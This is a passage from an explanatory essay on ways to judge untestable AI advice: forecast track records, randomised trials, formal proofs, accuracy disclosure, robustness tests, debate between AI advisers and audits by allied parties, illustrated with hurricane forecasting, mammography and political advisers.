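The official forecasters could usually see the model's output before they issued their own forecasts. Where the model was more accurate, they would have done better on average by copying it, but they couldn't have known that in its first season.

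The Center's forecasters came to trust Google's model in steps. Norcross (2026) reports in *Thinking about El Niño, Hurricane Season 2026, and AI* that Google let outsiders run the model on past storms before the season, and it did very well. The Center then consulted it alongside many other models. By October 2025, forecasters trusted the model enough to predict that Hurricane Melissa, then a Category 1 storm, would reach Category 5, the highest category. Melissa hit Jamaica at Category 5.

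A year later, the Center relied on the model again. Conventional models at first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards Louisiana, while DeepMind's predicted the western Florida Panhandle. The Center based its forecast on DeepMind's, and Isaias came ashore near Destin, in the Panhandle. In KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias*, the Center's director, Michael Brennan, says it did so because the AI models had performed well, they changed less from one run to the next than the conventional ones, and his staff knew what data had gone into DeepMind's.

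One storm proves little, as both the Center and Google DeepMind note in Freedman (2025), *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model*. Even a season is a smaller test than it seems, because the Center's 240 Atlantic forecasts in 2025 covered only 13 storms, and forecasts of the same storm made six hours apart tend to share errors.

A good record on one question may also be no guide to accuracy on another. The European weather centre's AI model predicted storms' paths better than the official forecasts did in 2025, but Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that it had no skill in predicting their strength. Brennan says that earlier AI models of this kind were trained on general weather data, whereas the Center helped Google train its model on detailed records of hurricanes. Knowing how a model was built can therefore help people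 judge where to trust its record, even if nobody can explain its forecasts.

A forecaster also doesn't have to decide for herself how much to trust the model. The Center's HCCA aid combines the forecasts of several models, weighting them by past performance and correcting their usual biases. It calculates from data the best weight on advice described in the hospital manager's example. By 6 September 2026, HCCA had predicted storms' strength better that year than either the official forecasts or DeepMind's model, which were about level, according to a tally in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that the Center added DeepMind's model to some of its combined forecasts that year.

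Developers can update an AI weather model within months or even weeks, and each new version lacks the old one's track record. They can test the new version on past storms, but that test is weaker if it was trained on those storms.

Hurricanes also suit this method unusually well, because forecasts can be checked within days and don't affect the storm's path. But when a judge jails a defendant before trial, no one can learn how the defendant would have behaved if released.

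### Randomised trials

A trial can show whether using the advice helps patients. Researchers randomly assign some patients to care that uses the advice and others to care that doesn't, then compare how the two groups fare. They don't need to know why the advice works or what would have happened to a particular patient under the other kind of care.

The philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that medicine should judge AI programs by testing whether they do what their makers claim. He argued that medical knowledge of causes is often patchy and sometimes wrong, so an explanation can be worth less than a careful test. Doctors once gave aspirin without being sure how it worked, and they still give lithium for bipolar disorder on the same basis. London would limit a program to the task and setting in which it has been tested.

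A convincing explanation can lead doctors to give harmful treatment. People who have irregular extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s many doctors gave them drugs that suppressed the extra beats. The reasoning was easy to follow, and the drugs did suppress the beats. But Echt and colleagues (1991) then reported a trial of two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, in about 1,500 patients. Over an average of ten months, 63 patients taking the drugs died, compared with 26 taking a placebo. Doctors who required trial evidence, rather than just a good explanation, would not have prescribed the drugs.

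AI has also been tested in large trials. In Sweden, Hernström and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either in the usual way, by two radiologists, or with an AI that scored each scan for risk and marked suspicious areas without explaining why. Most scans with low scores then went to one radiologist instead of two. Radiologists using the AI found 338 cancers, compared with 262 in the other group, with 44 percent fewer readings and almost no increase in false alarms. Finding more cancers doesn't necessarily save more lives, because some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm.

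Trials test both a program's advice and what doctors do with it, so an accurate program that everybody ignores will fail. That is the right result for a hospital deciding whether to buy the program, but it may understate how good the advice is. Trials are also slow, and the company may be selling a different version by the time one ends. They also need many similar cases to randomise, which a central bank or a company planning a merger doesn't have.

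### Proofs that a machine can check

In mathematics, a single answer can come with a proof that a computer can check. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from the steps before it. The proof must be written in a formal language that leaves nothing to the reader's judgement. The check is the same whether a professor, a student or an AI wrote the proof, and whether or not the author had an interest in the result.

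Machine checking can help when people can't fully verify a result, as with Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture. The conjecture says that no way of packing equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. Hales announced a proof in 1998 that relied on long computer calculations. After years of work, the referees said they were 99 percent certain it was right but couldn't check everything. Hales then led a project to write the whole proof in a form that machines could check, and finished it in 2014.

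AI now produces proofs faster than referees can read them. In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was releasing 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not made public. Many, but not all, come with formal proofs in Lean. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. A mathematician who wants to build on one of those results still has to find any errors herself or wait for someone else to.

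Even with a formal proof, a person has to check that the formal statement matches the claim in the paper's title. Lean, for example, treats any number divided by zero as zero, so a statement that fails to exclude division by zero might be provable for a reason unrelated to the mathematician's question. Reading a statement and its definitions is usually much less work than reading a proof, but only someone who knows the subject can do it.

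A valid proof also doesn't have to help anyone understand why the result is true. In 2016, Heule, Kullmann and Marek proved that the whole numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be divided into two groups so that neither contains a Pythagorean triple, but the numbers from 1 to 7,825 can't. A Pythagorean triple is three whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, where the squares of the first two add up to the square of the third. Software has checked their proof, which took up about 200 terabytes and which no human will ever read.

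Mathematicians have mixed feelings about such results. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), William Thurston discussed an earlier case, the 1976 computer-assisted proof that four colours are enough for any map. He thought the controversy had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was true and arose because mathematicians wanted to understand why it was. The lack of a readable proof doesn't matter to an engineer who only needs the answer, but a mathematician may have wanted the theorem mainly for the ideas such a proof would have given her.

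Few decisions outside mathematics and computing can use this kind of guarantee. A program can prove that a nurses' timetable breaks none of the hospital's rules, because those rules are written down, but nobody can write down axioms that would prove a patient will recover.

### Disclosing how good an adviser is

When people can't check an answer, an auditor might still tell them how good the adviser is. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) tested how much this helps. Its 545 participants read transcripts from a 1950s American game show in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person, and guessed which one was telling the truth. They then saw an AI's guesses and could switch to them. The AI was right in one, two or three of the five transcripts, depending on the group, and half the participants were told its score.

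| AI's accuracy | Change in participants' accuracy, score hidden | Change, score disclosed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **20%** | −5 points | No real change |
| **40%** | −2 points (not significant) | +2 points (not significant) |
| **60%** | +10 points | +10 points |

Disclosing the AI's accuracy protected people from the worst adviser but made no difference with the best, apparently because participants expected any AI to be right about 60 percent of the time and the best adviser's score only confirmed this. Disclosure may have had so little effect in the age-guessing experiment for a similar reason, since people who weren't told the AI's accuracy already had a fairly good idea of it.

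The informed participants still underused the advice. With the best adviser, their final answers were right 46 percent of the time, compared with the 60 percent they would have reached by always copying it.

In a market, people must also choose between advisers. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, gave 330 participants 30 decisions each, such as whether a hotel review was fake. For each decision, they could use their own judgement or hand it to one of ten AIs. Good AIs were right 90 percent of the time and poor ones 15 percent. Some participants saw only the AIs' names. Others also saw an accuracy label for each AI, but a third of the poor AIs had a high score too.

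| Poor AIs among the ten | Decisions handed to a poor AI, no labels | Decisions handed to a poor AI, with labels | Expected accuracy of an AI with a high score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **3** | 32% | 6% | 81% |
| **6** | 57% | 35% | 65% |
| **9** | 92% | 85% | 34% |

The last column follows from the set-up. When six AIs are poor, four good AIs and two poor ones have high scores, so one picked at random from the high scorers will be right 65 percent of the time. The researchers expected people to be right about 55 percent of the time on their own, so the label makes the AIs worth using. When nine AIs are poor, only one of the four high scorers is good, so the label is nearly worthless and people should ignore all the AIs.

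The labels helped people choose a better AI, but participants with labels handed over about as many decisions, on average, as those without. Another group faced nine poor AIs and one good one, and could see exactly which was good. They handed only 58 percent of their decisions to an AI, good or poor, and earned about a fifth less than if they had handed over all of them. Disclosure can help people avoid bad advice, but it evidently doesn't overcome their preference for their own judgement.

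In both experiments, the researchers supplied the scores, so participants had no reason to distrust them. But sellers have an incentive to publish flattering results and leave out the rest. Epic reported much better results for its sepsis model than the University of Michigan found. A useful audit therefore has to be done by someone independent of the seller, on test cases the seller hasn't seen.

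### Testing advice that has no right answer

An auditor can't score an adviser on questions whose right answers nobody will ever know, and managers ask chatbots many such questions. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose testing how well a recommendation holds up when the question changes. An auditor could apply this test to a language model's advice that a hospital buy a scanner rather than lease it.

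| Change to the question | Rating if the recommendation flips |
| --- | --- |
| **None, ask again** | No warrant |
| **Mention leasing first, or reword the question** | No warrant |
| **Add a plausible detail, such as a possible move in two years** | Conditional warrant |
| **Ask about a broader or related case, such as other large equipment** | Basic warrant |

A recommendation that passes all four tests is well supported. The rating "conditional" may be the most useful to a manager, because it shows her which fact to check before buying.

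*Building Political Superintelligence*, by Free Systems, a research group that studies AI and politics, describes an AI that would fail early. Its recommendations on how to vote on shareholder proposals matched those of professional advisers quite well, but small changes in a proposal's wording could easily reverse them.

Vardi and Sedoc checked their ratings against human opinion. For all seven models they tested, people agreed more with one another on questions where the model's recommendation had a stronger rating, and the link was statistically significant for six of them. The ratings also contained information that the models' stated confidence did not.

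The test measures stability, and bad advice can be stable. A model that always recommended the most expensive option would pass every test. Agreement among people doesn't show that the advice is correct either, since they may share the model's mistake. The paper distinguishes warrant from correctness, and a company that buys such a certificate should too. The test can justify rejecting a recommendation that changes with the order of the options, but passing it doesn't justify believing a recommendation.

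### Rival advisers

Courts use an older method, letting both sides argue. The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts worked out when this reveals the truth in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986). Advisers in their model can hide evidence but, unlike those in Crawford and Sobel's, can't lie.

Suppose a judge has to set damages between 0 and 100, and the true loss is 60. Both sides have all the documents. The claimant produces only those that show a loss of at least 60. An unsophisticated judge takes this at face value and picks the middle of the remaining range, which is 80. The defendant then has a reason to produce the documents that show a loss of at most 60, which leaves 60 as the only possible answer. Whenever the judge is about to set the wrong award, the side it would hurt gains by revealing more, so the judge can reach the right answer without thinking about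 anyone's motives.

A sophisticated judge would award 60 even without the defendant, because she would infer that a claimant who could prove more would have done so.

This reasoning fails if the judge can't follow the evidence. Suppose the two sides present statistical models that she can't assess, one showing a loss of 90 and the other a loss of 10. Each side can then claim anything, and she may reward whichever expert speaks better. Competition also fails if the rivals want the same thing. Two companies selling diagnostic programs will each point out the other's errors, but neither will tell the hospital that it would do better without one. A patient in dispute with an insurer may also lack the data and money to make the opposing case.

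Khan and colleagues (2024) tried the method with AI advisers in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Two language models argued for different answers to a question about a story that the human judges hadn't read. The judges picked the right answer 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without debate. The models could quote from the story, and software showed the judges which quotations were genuine, so the judges had some evidence that neither side could fake, much as in Milgrom and Roberts's model.

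*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) tested debate with weaker language models as judges. Debate helped on questions about a text that the judge couldn't see. On other kinds of question, such as mathematics, the benefit over letting the judge answer alone was mixed. Debate seems to be better at bringing out facts that a judge can recognise than at giving the judge the ability to recognise them.

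### Paying the people who lose

None of these methods will persuade someone who believes the advice but opposes it because following it will cost her money. If the people who benefit gain more than she loses, they could compensate her, but she, like the groups in Acemoglu and Robinson's argument, may doubt that they would keep paying.

Suppose software would save an insurer $150,000 over ten years and cost a claims reviewer $10,000 a year in lost earnings, or $100,000 in total. The insurer offers her $12,000 a year for ten years. If she is sure the insurer will pay, she gains $20,000 and should accept. But once the software is running, the insurer no longer needs her cooperation. If she thinks there is an even chance that it will stop paying after five years, she can expect only $90,000, which is less than she would lose. She will then refuse the deal, even though both would gain if the insurer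 kept paying.

The insurer could solve this by paying her $110,000 in advance and still keep $40,000. It would then carry the risk that the software doesn't work or that she obstructs it anyway. Splitting the payment, or putting the money in a fund that neither side controls alone, divides the risk between them.

Dockworkers on the US Pacific coast made a deal of this kind in 1960. Their union accepted new machinery and gave up rules that had protected jobs, and the employers agreed to pay $29 million over five and a half years towards early retirement and guaranteed earnings. The union could still close the ports if the employers stopped paying. Twelve nurses in a hospital's paperwork department have much less power to enforce a promise once the software can do their work.

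Compensation can also lead people to accept bad advice. In Sialkot, the researchers already knew the die saved material when they offered the cutters a month's pay. A company that pays off its critics before testing a tool may silence the people who would have found its faults.

### Advisers audited by one's own side

The researcher Carl Shulman thinks that political leaders will come to follow AI advisers far more capable than today's. In an interview with Rob Wiblin for the podcast 80,000 Hours, he argues that the leaders of a country such as the United States or China could have their allies build the adviser, or at least audit it, so they wouldn't need to trust a company or their opponents. Leaders have good reason to want accurate advice, because they may lose power if they get poor results.

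Shulman's main example is the COVID-19 pandemic. He thinks local officials in Wuhan may have played down the first cases to protect their careers. With a trusted AI adviser, they could have reported the outbreak and pointed to its advice if their superiors complained. American politicians hesitated to spend more on vaccines before trials had finished, because they would have looked foolish if the vaccines had failed. He argues that if everybody had known an honest AI recommended the spending, politicians who followed the advice could have defended a failure more easily, and those who ignored it would have looked worse if things went badly.

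The legislature's recommendations seem to have given Kentucky's bail judges this kind of protection. But the protection works whether or not the advice is correct, so Shulman's argument depends on leaders being able to tell an honest adviser from a dishonest one.

One of Wiblin's objections to Shulman is that some political questions may be unanswerable, however clever the adviser. Shulman replies that some people already forecast such things better than others, so skill at it is possible.

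Wiblin also doubts that people would believe the adviser, even if it had an excellent track record, since they trust all sorts of unreliable sources now. Shulman answers that leaders can change their own behaviour without convincing everyone else. He adds that if even 5 percent of voters switched parties because of honest advice, politicians would have to respond. His answer addresses the public's mistrust better than the leaders' own. An audit by allies can show a president that the adviser isn't working for his enemies, but he would still need a track record to know whether its forecasts are any good.

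The hardest objection is that better advice also helps people who want the other side to fail. In 2020, President Trump wanted a vaccine before the election, and Wiblin asks whether Trump's opponents might have used their own AI to find ways to delay it. Shulman accepts that parties sometimes cause failures for which voters blame the government. He thinks this works only because voters can't tell who is responsible, and that honest AI would help them find out. His reply assumes that voters would trust the AI, which Wiblin had already questioned.

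People like news that flatters their side, and Shulman warns that some may ask for an AI that protects their beliefs instead of testing them. A government could also train its officials' AI advisers to increase loyalty, and later leaders might grow up believing what those advisers say. He expects AI to make public understanding either much better or much worse, and his best guess is much better. Free Systems, which is similarly hopeful, adds that companies control today's AI agents and can alter them at any time. A leader's allies would therefore have to repeat their audit of a model whenever the company changed it.

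If AI advisers audited by opposing parties gave the same answer, a voter who understood neither adviser would have better evidence than either could provide alone, because at least one party would have preferred a different answer. Shulman touches on this advantage of separate audits when he imagines an AI built by conservatives telling conservatives that vaccines work. The evidence would be weaker if both advisers had learned from the same data, because they could then make the same mistakes.
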